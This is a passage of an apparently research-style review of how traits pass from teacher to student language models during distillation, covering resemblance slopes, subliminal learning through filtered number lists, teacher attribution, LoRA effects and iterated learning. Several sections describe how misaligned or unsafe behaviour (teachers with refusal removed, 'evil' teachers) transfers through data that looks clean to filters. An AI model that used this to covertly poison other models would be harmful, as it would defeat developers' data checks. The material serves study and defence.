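The rates come from Tang and Yen, but the values of b were calculated for this report, each from only two teachers. For Qwen2.5-7B with the Qwen3-32B teachers, dividing the students' difference of 0.277 by the teachers' difference of 0.314 gives b = 0.88.

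These slopes are rough estimates. Tang and Yen retrained the Qwen2.5-7B and Granite students of the Qwen3-32B teachers with two more random seeds, which changed the order of the data and the starting values of the added weights. Over the three runs, b ranged from 0.60 to 0.88 (average 0.74) for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.53 to 0.75 (average 0.62) for Granite. The run in the table gave the highest value for both students. The harm-avoiding teacher's student was more cautious in every run, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

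Two teachers aren't enough to test whether the relationship is linear, because a line fits any two points. The unmodified Qwen3-32B, with a harm avoidance of 0.506, provides a third point. It differs from the harm-avoiding teacher by 0.057, and their Qwen2.5-7B students differ by 0.132, which gives a slope of about 2.3. The unmodified and harm-accepting teachers differ by 0.257 and their students by 0.146, which gives a slope of 0.57. A line fitted to all three points has a slope of 0.79.

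The Mistral results are weaker for every student, and Granite's two students are nearly the same. Tang and Yen didn't isolate the cause. A shared developer doesn't seem to be enough for strong resemblance, because Ministral-8B also comes from Mistral and had a slope of only 0.22.

When the Qwen3-32B teachers only scored text written by the students, the students still resembled them, but less closely. Averaged over three runs, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4% of cases with the harm-accepting teacher as scorer and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. The figures for Granite were 33.4% and 42.5%. These differences make b about 0.24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.29 for Granite. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's difference came from the harm-accepting teacher, since students scored by the unmodified teacher avoided harm in 35.5% of cases. But the scoring runs also used a peak learning rate one tenth as high, so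 the comparison doesn't show that scoring is an inherently weaker way to pass on a trait.

Leaving out the tokens on which the two teachers would have disagreed lowers the slope b from 0.88 to 0.62 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.75 to 0.30 for Granite. The most frequent of these tokens are ordinary words, punctuation and formatting. For example, the teachers would have disagreed on 35% of the appearances of "How" in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, and on none in the harm-avoiding teacher's. The Granite result is convincing because 0.30 is far below the slope in any of its three ordinary runs, which left no tokens out. The Qwen2.5-7B result is less convincing because one of its ordinary runs had a slope of 0.60.

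Later training can change the level of a trait without removing the difference between students. Tang and Yen further trained students of the unmodified and harm-accepting teachers with direct preference optimization. The two Granite students' scores rose from 0.447 and 0.281 to 0.725 and 0.655, and the slope between them fell from 0.65 to 0.27. The Qwen2.5-7B students' scores rose from 0.456 and 0.310 to 0.521 and 0.393, but the slope fell only from 0.57 to 0.50.

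Ordinary fine-tuning on safety data reduced harm avoidance to below 8% in all four students and made them more willing to comply with harmful requests. It also brought b close to zero for Qwen2.5-7B, because two students that almost never avoid harm can't differ much in how often they avoid it. So a low b can mean either that a bad teacher's influence has gone or that every student is now equally bad.

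### Transfer ratios

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, identified a direction in a teacher model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and subtracted it while the model wrote. The more they subtracted, the less the model refused. They applied five strengths of this subtraction to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, collected answers to harmless prompts at each strength, and trained a student from the same model family on each set of answers. They also trained a control student on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts.

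Their transfer ratio is

τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (altered teacher's rate − unaltered teacher's rate),

where the rate is the percentage of 100 harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer, as judged by GPT-4.1. This is the resemblance slope for a population of two teachers, the altered one and the original.

The unaltered Llama teacher gave unsafe answers to 1% of the prompts and its control student to 2%. For Qwen, the figures were 4% and 6%. The table shows by how many percentage points the altered teachers and their students exceeded those rates.

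| Strength | Llama teacher's rise | Llama student's rise | τ | Qwen teacher's rise | Qwen student's rise | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +13 | −1 | −0.08 | +19 | +6 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | +44 | +3 | 0.07 | +55 | +19 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | +93 | +23 | 0.25 | +79 | +35 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | +96 | +31 | 0.32 | +88 | +54 | 0.61 |

At the weakest strength, 0.05, Qwen's ratio was 1.00, but only because the teacher and the student each gave one more unsafe answer than their controls. König and colleagues call the ratios at that strength unreliable.

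The Llama students stayed safe until their teacher was almost completely compromised. König and colleagues suggest that the student's own safety training resists the teacher's influence up to a threshold. They also argue that Llama's threshold can't be due to a weak signal, since Qwen students changed at the same mild strengths. The evidence for this is weak at a strength of 0.10, where the Qwen student's six extra unsafe answers out of 100 could easily be chance. It is stronger at 0.15, where the Llama student gave three more unsafe answers than its control and the Qwen student gave 19 more.

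A single slope would give misleading predictions here because it depends on which teachers are included. Fitting a line to the original Llama teacher and the three mildest alterations gives a b of about 0.06, while including the two strongest raises it to 0.30. A developer who tested only mildly unsafe teachers would conclude that unsafe behaviour hardly passes on. The strongest alteration also made 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs degenerate, so König and colleagues consider the ratio of 0.25 more reliable than the ratio of 0.32.

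### Similarity scores and attribution

Researchers usually can't alter a company's model and retrain its students, so they compare finished models instead. Similarity between two models is harder to interpret than b, because they may behave alike simply because both do a task correctly.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, deal with this by ignoring the steps a task requires. They gave 18 models customer-service tasks, such as cancelling a flight, and treated a software tool as required if every successful model had used it. Their score combines how similarly models choose optional tools, order their calls (for example, checking a record after changing it), and reuse one tool's output in another.

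In a test of the score, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was trained on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at work. The student's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek-R1, whose records it had not been trained on, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. A cruder measure, which compares the full graphs of tool calls, rose from 0.42 to 0.65 for Claude and from 0.39 to 0.59 for DeepSeek-R1. By that measure, the student seemed to have copied DeepSeek-R1 too, presumably because it had become better at the tasks. The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 serves as a control, though a student trained on DeepSeek-R1's records would have been a better one.

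Among existing models from other companies, the thinking version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 was the most similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It scored 82.7%, compared with 83.0% for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1. Yang and colleagues interpret this as inherited behaviour. The result fits Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot copied Claude, but the gap is small, since GLM-4.6 scored 80.3% and GPT-4.1 scored 79.5%. There is also no control version of Kimi K2 trained without the suspected data.

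Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compares how often coding models take each kind of action. A student trained on Claude 3.7's work differed from Claude 3.7 by 0.25, on a scale where zero means they take each kind of action equally often. Models from the same family but different generations differed by about 0.52, and the same model in two software frameworks differed by 0.53. The student-teacher figure comes from a single pair, both working in the same framework. Oderinwale doesn't compare the student with its base model, so we can't tell how much of the resemblance came from the teacher.

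Attribution uses resemblance to identify an unknown teacher. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, replace every word of an answer with a tag for its part of speech and count the sequences of three, four and five tags. They build a profile of each candidate teacher, discard patterns that all the candidates share, and test whether the student is closer to one candidate than the other candidates typically are to it. The last step matters because a model with a bland style is close to all the others.

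Jang and colleagues tested the method on 12 public models that other groups had made by further training two students of DeepSeek-R1. Ten of the 12 had not been trained on any more of R1's answers since the original distillation. The method named R1 as the teacher of all 12, on both mathematics and conversation prompts, and correctly found no sign of R1 in the two original base models. In a separate test, it identified the teachers of 18 of 19 students in mathematics and 15 of 19 in conversation, and it never named another candidate when the true teacher was missing from the list. Its accuracy fell sharply when the candidates were closely related. Later fine-tuning can also hide an earlier teacher, so failing to detect a teacher doesn't prove that the student never learned from it.

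If we identify students' teachers by similarity and then measure b from the same behaviour, students that resemble no teacher will drop out of the sample and b will be too high. Lewens's objection applies here too, and in this case it affects the estimate. An auditor could reduce the problem by using grammar to identify teachers and harm avoidance to measure b, provided the two aren't linked.

### Populations, homes and foster parents

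A trait's heritability depends on the population and its conditions, so it can differ from place to place. *Greater climate change adaptation potential in populations of Quercus macrocarpa*, a study of bur oaks, therefore calculates the response to selection separately for each population in each garden. The variation in a wild population comes from its history, whereas Tang and Yen, and König and colleagues, chose how much their teachers would differ. Their teachers were also versions of one model, altered in one respect. Commercial teachers differ in many ways, so a slope fitted to them would mix the effects of those differences.

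The mathematics experiment with 11 teachers shows how much the measured resemblance depends on which teachers are included. For the Qwen-2.5-7B student, choosing the strongest teacher gave a selection term of 8.0 points and a student 3.4 points above the average, so about 0.4 of the teacher's advantage passed to the student. For the same student and trait, a line fitted only to the five teachers tabulated earlier has a slope b of about −0.4, because the two strongest of those teachers produced worse students than the two weakest.

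Resemblance can also arise without copying. Children resemble their parents partly because they share a home, and students can similarly resemble their teachers because they share a base model. Suppose models built on base P tend to flatter at a rate of 0.5 and models built on base Q at 0.3. One teacher, built on P, flatters at 0.6, and another, built on Q, at 0.3. Each trains a student built on its own base. The students learn nothing about flattery from this training, so they flatter at the usual rates for their bases, 0.5 and 0.3. The slope is 0.2/0.3, or 0.67, even though neither student copied its teacher's flattery.

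Biologists separate such causes by cross-fostering, or moving newborn animals to other parents' nests. The equivalent in distillation is to train copies of one base model on different teachers' outputs. In the invented case, students built on P would flatter at 0.5 whichever teacher they had, and b would be zero. Tang and Yen use this design, with pairs of students that start from the same weights and differ only in their teacher. König and colleagues' students share a family with their teachers, but so do their control students. The shared family may make copying easier, but it can't by itself explain why students of different versions of the teacher differ.

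In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a design they call cross-tuning. They fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, three times on each of two sets of instructions with answers. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as changing a decision when a 90% survival rate is restated as a 10% death rate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a measure of how well the models form groups, where 1 is perfect, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028.

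That result held up in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. But both scores are low, so most of the variation fits neither grouping. The collections also didn't come from teachers with known biases, so the experiment doesn't give a value for b. It suggests b would be small for these biases, since swapping the data changed them less than swapping the base model did.

Other traits may depend much more on later training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that most base models rarely follow cues such as a user's stated opinion, and that the tendency comes largely from the training that turns them into assistants. A teacher that takes part in that training should be more likely to pass on its own level of flattery than its susceptibility to survival rates. This is a prediction, because neither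 study compared students whose teachers differed in the trait.

Traits can also be linked in one model and separate in another. The same paper tested whether an internal signal for one cue-following bias could detect related ones. The signal scored 0.79 in a Qwen model and 0.55 in a Llama model (0.5 is chance). Teaching the Qwen model one of these biases might therefore change the others too, while the others might not change in the Llama model.

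The slope b is unreliable when the teachers barely differ in a trait. Tang and Yen found no consistent effect of the teacher on how often students complied with harmful requests. On one of their two tests, the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding Qwen3-32B teachers had compliance rates of 0.307 and 0.314, and their Qwen2.5-7B students had rates of 0.421 and 0.407. These rates make b about −2, but dividing by a difference of 0.007 magnifies noise, so the estimate is not evidence about whether a teacher that did comply more would pass that on to its students.

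With many teachers, noise in their measured traits has the opposite effect and flattens the slope. Suppose teachers' true flattery rates average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and researchers test each teacher on 100 independent prompts. The true rates have a variance of 0.01, and the limited number of prompts adds about 0.0023 to the variance of the measured rates. The measured slope will be about 81% of the true one, so a true b of 0.75 will be measured as about 0.61. Testing each teacher on 1,000 prompts would raise the measured b to about 0.73.

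## Traits passed on through unrelated data

Tang and Yen's teachers passed on an attitude to harm through answers about science and mathematics. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that used training text with even less content. The researchers instructed a GPT-4.1 model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in a fixed format. They then fine-tuned the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction, and asked it about its favourite animal.

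Cloud and colleagues call it subliminal learning when a student model acquires a trait from data whose meaning is unrelated to the trait. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that such students mentioned their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for control students, whose teacher had no favourite.

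Harmful behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code often starts giving harmful answers on other subjects, which researchers call misalignment. Number lists from a misaligned teacher made students misaligned too, even after Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training students on a misaligned teacher's written-out reasoning had the same effect, although they kept only correct, harmless examples. Students of aligned teachers didn't become misaligned.

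Whether a trait passes to the student seems to depend on how closely its base model matches the teacher's, rather than on hints in the numbers that the filter missed. Cloud and colleagues read many examples and asked language models to look for the traits, but neither method reliably found them. Stronger evidence came from changing the student. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student, whereas a hint with a general meaning should have affected both. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because both models came from the same checkpoint. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in Nature in 2026, gives the condition as the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

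### A small step from a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a teacher and a student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

A simplified version shows why. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J be a matrix that describes how the outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

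Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on these outputs.

A hypothetical model has two weights, u and v, which both start at zero. Its fondness for owls equals v, and the number it writes equals u + v. A teacher raises v to 0.1, so it writes 0.1. A student that learns to write 0.1 changes both weights equally, because both affect the number equally, and ends with 0.05 for each. It has half of the teacher's fondness for owls, though its training included no questions about them. If the student's number were u − v instead, learning to write 0.1 would lower v to −0.05, so its fondness for owls would fall. Two networks with different starting weights can differ in this way, because the effect of a change depends on the weights a network already has.

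A student can move towards the teacher overall without gaining a particular trait. Suppose the teacher has u = −0.2 and v = 0.1, so it writes −0.1. The student copies this by moving both weights to −0.05, which brings it closer to the teacher, as the theorem requires, but makes it less fond of owls.

The theorem also covers only one small step, and real distillation takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps may no longer point towards the teacher, particularly if the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point.

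Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this in a small network. Their teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits using ten outputs, and had three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognized 55% of digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. About 78% of its training steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition, but the average alignment was only 0.0075 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from the steps, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still learned to match the spare outputs just as well. Very weak alignment was enough to pass on digit recognition in this network, but language models are far larger and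 might behave differently.

### What carries the trait

Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* offered an early explanation, that particular words and numbers are linked inside a model, so making "owl" more likely also makes a certain number more likely. Telling a Qwen model that it loves one of these numbers can make it favour the linked animal. But Schrodi and colleagues found that traits still transferred without the linked numbers, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*.

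Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions in a list where a teacher that loves owls and one that loves cats would write different next tokens. Leaving those positions out of training removes most of the transfer. Tang and Yen ran a similar test by excluding the tokens on which their teachers would have differed, though this removed less of the effect.

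Blank and colleagues argue that the student learns a steering vector from such tokens. A steering vector is a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity, like the one König and colleagues subtracted to make their teachers refuse less. Blank's team measured the average shift in the teacher's internal activity caused by the instruction to love an animal, and the average shift in the student's caused by training. The two shifts became closely aligned during training. Removing the shift from the teacher while it wrote its lists prevented nearly all of the transfer, and undoing the student's shift removed more than half of its new preference.

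This account also predicts which traits will pass on. Across 16 animals in a Qwen model, the preference a steering vector could produce directly correlated at 0.75 with the preference students acquired. Preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no effect didn't transfer. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that, in a much smaller model, this kind of association disappeared once they controlled for the strength of each teacher's own preference.

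Aden-Ali and colleagues offer a more general account in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, based on an approximate regularity in language models. For an instruction s, a prompt p and a response r,

log P(r | s, p) ≈ ψ(s) · φ(p, r),

where ψ and φ are lists of numbers that represent the instruction and the prompt with its response. Changing the instruction from a neutral one to "love owls" changes ψ by a fixed amount, d. Every response then has a score, d · φ(p, r), which measures how much more likely the owl instruction makes it. Even a list of numbers has such a score. Lecture notes from MIT explain that weak correlations of this kind can add up over a data set, and suggest that training amplifies tendencies the model already had.

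Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, tested whether the small effects of individual responses add up during training. They proved that the average score of a biased teacher's own responses is never negative, because it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the biased and neutral models. For single training steps, the correlation between a response's score and the student's movement towards the trait was only 0.05 to 0.27. Over 200 steps on groups of responses sorted by score, it was 0.77 to 0.85, though averaging over groups would raise the correlation anyway by removing noise. A further experiment is more persuasive, because penalizing movement in the trait's direction during training reduced malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45%.

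These accounts are largely compatible. Divergence tokens carry the signal in the text, the student learns a steering vector from it, and the log-linear account explains how large numbers of tiny effects combine.

Researchers agree less about whether the order of the numbers matters. Cloud and colleagues, and later Schrodi and colleagues, found that shuffling a teacher's numbers among its responses sharply reduced transfer. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how often the teacher began a list with it. Their small Pythia models kept 40–92% of the transfer, but OLMo models kept only 5–36%. Frequencies alone seem to account for much of the transfer in some models and little in others.

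### How closely the base models must match

Tang and colleagues also varied what the teacher and student shared, using versions of Pythia-160M (160 million parameters) that differed in starting weights, pretraining data order, or both. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and the typical gain among those students.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
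|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared start therefore makes transfer much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only shared starts. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so those results may overstate how much transfer occurs in ordinary distillation.

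Teacher-student pairs that shared the same model had no consistent advantage when the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities. But those probabilities covered animal names even where no animal appeared in the text. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding animal names sharply reduced the transfer.

### An artefact of low-rank fine-tuning?

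Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weight matrix W₀ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have, and α sets its scale. Full fine-tuning can change every weight freely.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer was weak at very low LoRA ranks, strongest at middle ranks and weak again at high ranks. It disappeared with full fine-tuning, which Blank and colleagues also found in three models. Transfer also depended on context. In one setting, a student trained under Qwen's standard opening instruction named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when that instruction was present and 12.9% when it was missing, compared with 8.9% before training. Nief and colleagues concluded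 that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of the training method.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) traced the weak results at low ranks to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Nief and colleagues had used one rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng's team tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 different lists, however, students at every tested rank acquired the preference strongly, as did the fully fine-tuned student.

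This shows that transfer doesn't require LoRA. Tang and colleagues reached the same conclusion by fully fine-tuning Pythia-160M. Both groups also produced transfer with plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had thought too simple an optimizer. But Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their results show what can happen rather than what a typical developer would see. They also did little to address how transfer depends on context.

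Feng and colleagues think that restrictions on training favour simple changes, and that a general liking for cats is a simpler way to fit the lists than memorizing them. This fits the finding that penalties on large weight changes also increased transfer. Yet *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) substantially reduced transfer by penalizing departures from the original model's outputs, mainly early in training. Kitkana and Arora tried a similar penalty in their digit network, and accuracy fell only from 55% to 49%. A developer can't assume that keeping a student close to its starting point will protect it from transfer.

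### Other models and more data

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and added actors, politicians and lists of chess moves. The main result held up, but its strength varied greatly. A Qwen student of a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Some Qwen students became less likely than their controls to name the teacher's animal, among them those whose teachers loved elephants, dogs and tigers. Chess moves generally worked less well than numbers.

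Ministral-8B hardly changed, but teachers can still influence it. Tang and Yen's Ministral-8B students picked up some of their teachers' attitude to harm from ordinary reasoning answers.

Larger data sets make the effect stronger and more exact. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes students trained on lists from teachers that each favoured one of 16 animals. With 1,000 lists, the teacher's animal gained more than any other in only two of the 16 cases, and a teacher that favoured tigers could produce a student that preferred lions. With 40,000 lists, the teacher's animal gained most in 14 cases. The number of different lists mattered even when the total amount of training stayed the same, as Feng and colleagues also found.

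In a test with a teacher instructed to be evil, the share of unsafe answers rose with the amount of data:

| Training data | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Control student | 2.0% |
| 10,000 lists | 10.7% |
| 20,000 lists | 23.0% |
| 40,000 lists | 33.7% |

These figures come from language models acting as judges, and human judges gave slightly higher ones. A developer who tries out a small sample of a data set could therefore miss a trait that the full set would pass on.

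### Nothing for the filter to select

In the Price equation with two levels, a filter acts through the covariance between an output's fitness and its trait. If the trait is mentioning owls, every list of numbers has a trait value of zero, so the covariance is zero whichever lists the filter keeps. The student still acquires the trait.

That equation assumed that a teacher's outputs show the trait at the teacher's own rate. Here the trait shows up in answers about animals, while the outputs are numbers, so the accounting needs an extra step from the teacher's trait to the trait in the text it wrote. Suppose an owl-loving teacher names owls in 90% of its answers about animals and its student does so in 60%, while a neutral teacher and its student both do so in 12%. The students' figures are in line with the results of Cloud and colleagues.

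| Change in percentage points | Owl-loving teacher | Neutral teacher |
|---|---|---|
| From teacher to number lists | −90 | −12 |
| From filtering | 0 | 0 |
| From number lists to student | +60 | +12 |
| Total | −30 | 0 |

The sums are correct but describe what happened poorly. They make the trait seem to vanish and then reappear during training, as if the student's base model had supplied it. Only a comparison with the control student shows that 48 of the 60 points came from having the owl-loving teacher.

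It is better to measure the trait on models. The teachers average 51% and the students 36%, so with one student per teacher, the selection term is zero and the transmission term is −15 points. If the lists had carried none of the trait, both students would have scored 12% and the transmission term would have been −39 points. The filtered lists look equally clean in both cases, but the resemblance slope b differs. It is the difference between the students' scores divided by the difference between the teachers', which is 48/78, or 0.62, in the first case and zero in the second.

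Choosing between teachers still matters. If the owl-loving teacher had three quarters of the students, the average across all students would be 48% instead of 36%. But a filter that looks for owls would treat both teachers' lists alike.

The outputs do vary in the hidden score from the log-linear account. When Liu and colleagues sorted a Qwen teacher's lists by a version of this score, students trained on the lowest-scoring lists acquired much less of the preference for owls. A developer could therefore select against the trait by filtering on the score, but would have to know which trait to look for. Selection can also introduce a trait. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge model can pass on a preference just by scoring a student's outputs. The transfer depends on a covariance between the judge's scores and how closely each output is tied to the preference inside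 the student. This counts as selection when the Price equation is applied to the hidden score, but as transmission when it is applied to the visible trait.

The hidden variation is tiny in any one output. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from a control teacher's, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. They concluded that the two sets weren't meaningfully separable, which is true of single lists but perhaps not of whole data sets. If the classifier's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, 0.53 means that their averages differ by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The average score of 10,000 lists has a standard error of a hundredth of a standard deviation, so the two sets' averages would be about ten standard errors apart.

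Measuring models still requires choosing the right trait. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from teachers that loved cats and others on numbers from teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, the first group named a cat in 42% of answers and the second in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. If the cat-loving teachers would have named cats nearly always and the cat-hating teachers nearly never, the slope b for loving cats is only about 0.03, even though both groups of students rose by more than 30 percentage points. The students mainly picked up the subject of cats and little of their teachers' attitude. The attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time if their teachers loved it and only 3% if their teachers hated it.

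Amjith and colleagues also found a way to look for a trait without guessing it first. They identified the trait of nearly every student by translating the change in its weights into the words the change made more likely. The method needs the weights before and after training, but not the training data.

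## What changes over many generations of copying

Most experiments on hidden traits stop after one student. But a student may later teach another model, and a change too small to notice in one step can build up over several. In the simplest lineage, each model teaches one student, so all change in the mean comes from transmission, as in the human chains described earlier. The long-run result depends on how the gap between student and teacher changes as the trait increases or decreases. If every student's flattery were 0.05 higher than its teacher's, flattery would rise until it reached its maximum. If students instead move towards a particular level, the change at each step will shrink as they get closer, like the darkening of Morin's photocopies.

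### Convergence on what learners already expect

Researchers call this process iterated learning when each learner picks up a behaviour from someone who acquired it in the same way. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends if every learner follows Bayes' rule. Learners start with a prior, P(h), the probability they give to each possible language h before hearing anything. After hearing some data d, they update it to

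P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d).

The prior covers everything that makes one language easier to learn than another, including memory limits and experience in other areas, so it needn't be inborn.

Suppose learners then choose a language at random in proportion to these updated probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chance of a learner speaking a given language converges on its prior probability, whatever the first speaker spoke. The central step is short. If the teachers' languages already follow the prior, then their utterances occur with exactly the probabilities P(d) that learners expect, and the share of learners who adopt h is

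Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h),

where the sums run over all possible data. The prior therefore reproduces itself. Other distributions move towards it because the first speaker's language enters the chain only once, while every learner applies the prior again. The exception is a chain in which nobody ever mistakes one language for another, where the first language lasts forever.

The result changes if learners always pick the most likely language. One of Griffiths and Kalish's examples has two languages, and each learner hears one utterance. The table, calculated for this report from their formulas, shows the chance that a learner speaks the first language when the chain starts with a speaker of the second. It assumes that the languages agree about half of all objects, speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, and learners give the first language a prior of 60%.

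| Generation | Learners choose at random by probability | Learners pick the likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 76.1% |
| 3 | 56.1% | 86.8% |
| Long run | 60.0% | 95.5% |

Half of the utterances fit both languages equally well. Learners who pick the most likely language always choose the first one in these cases, so a mild preference for it can have the same effect as a strong one. Any prior for the first language between 50% and 95% leads to the same result, 95.5%.

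*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes a similar model in which learners slightly prefer regular word forms to irregular ones. The strength of the preference did not affect the languages that emerged, but the less data each learner saw, the more regular the languages became. In an experiment by Tamariz and Kirby, each person copied the previous person's drawing. The drawings became simpler only when people had to work from memory. When the drawing stayed in view, errors still accumulated, but the copies remained as complex as the original.

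Language models partly resemble both kinds of learner. Training produces one set of weights, and Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the usual training method, can be interpreted as picking the likeliest hypothesis. The trained model then writes by choosing words at random according to its probabilities. Neither result applies exactly to distillation, but both suggest that a lineage will drift towards its base model's existing biases.

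Both also assume that every learner has the same prior, which would not hold in a lineage whose members start from different base models. According to *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, a study of language change in networks, Navarro and colleagues found that the stronger biases prevail when learners with different biases are in the same chain.

### How quickly the starting trait fades

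For traits measured as numbers, Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, give the size of each step. If learners expect an average of μ and everything follows bell curves, the mean changes in each generation by

λ(μ − z), with λ = σ² / (σ² + δ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in what learners observe and δ² is the variance of their prior. The resemblance slope b is then 1 − λ, and after n generations the chain retains bⁿ of its original distance from μ.

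The same bias can erase a trait quickly or slowly, depending on how many examples each learner sees, because more examples reduce the noise. In a hypothetical case where the noise in one example has the same variance as the prior, λ is 0.5 with one example per generation, and 0.1% of the original distance remains after ten generations. With nine examples per generation, λ falls to 0.1 and 35% remains.

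Thompson and Griffiths tested what happens when learners can also improve what they copy. They had 1,000 people design virtual arrowheads in chains of ten. Each person briefly saw the previous person's design, rebuilt it from memory, and tried out variations in four practice hunts. The chains were split into four groups, each with a different best possible design. Another 250 people only copied designs, which let the researchers estimate the shape that memory biased people towards.

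Designs showed no further trend after the third generation. By then they were about a third of the way from the favoured shape to the best one. People averaged 950 points when the best design was close to the favoured shape and 856 when it was furthest away. Nobody chose among teachers, so both the improvement and the limit on it came from transmission. A lineage of models could reach a similar compromise if each student copied its teacher and then had some reinforcement learning, since copying would keep pulling the lineage back towards the base model.

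### Passing text along without training

Chains of language models need the least compute when they involve no training. Researchers ask a model to retell a story, give the result to a fresh copy of the same model, and repeat, so only the text changes. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) uses this design to study attractors, which are stable forms that texts converge on from many starting points.

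Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) compared ChatGPT's retellings of stories with people's. When people pass stories along a chain, they tend to keep negative, social and stereotypical information better than other kinds. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, reports that many of the same biases appear when language models summarize the same stories.

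Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted how many details of the original story survived, which leaves out any details the reteller invents. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* reports that emotions stayed stable in a study that included invented details and had 1,068 people rate the emotions in the retellings. The two results may be compatible, since retellers could keep the negative details and add material that balances them.

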